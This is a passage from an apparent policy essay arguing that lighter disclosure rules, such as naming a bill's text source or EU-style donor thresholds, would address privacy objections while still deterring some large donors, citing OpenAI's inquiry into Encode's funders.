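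Legislators can meet much of this objection by requiring less disclosure. Naming the source of a bill's text takes one line on a form. The EU register requires a nonprofit to name only donors who give more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of its budget, so small donors stay unnamed. Such a rule would have let OpenAI look up Encode's main funders without sending a deputy to Calvin's home, but it would still make some large donors withdraw, especially from causes that powerful companies dislike.
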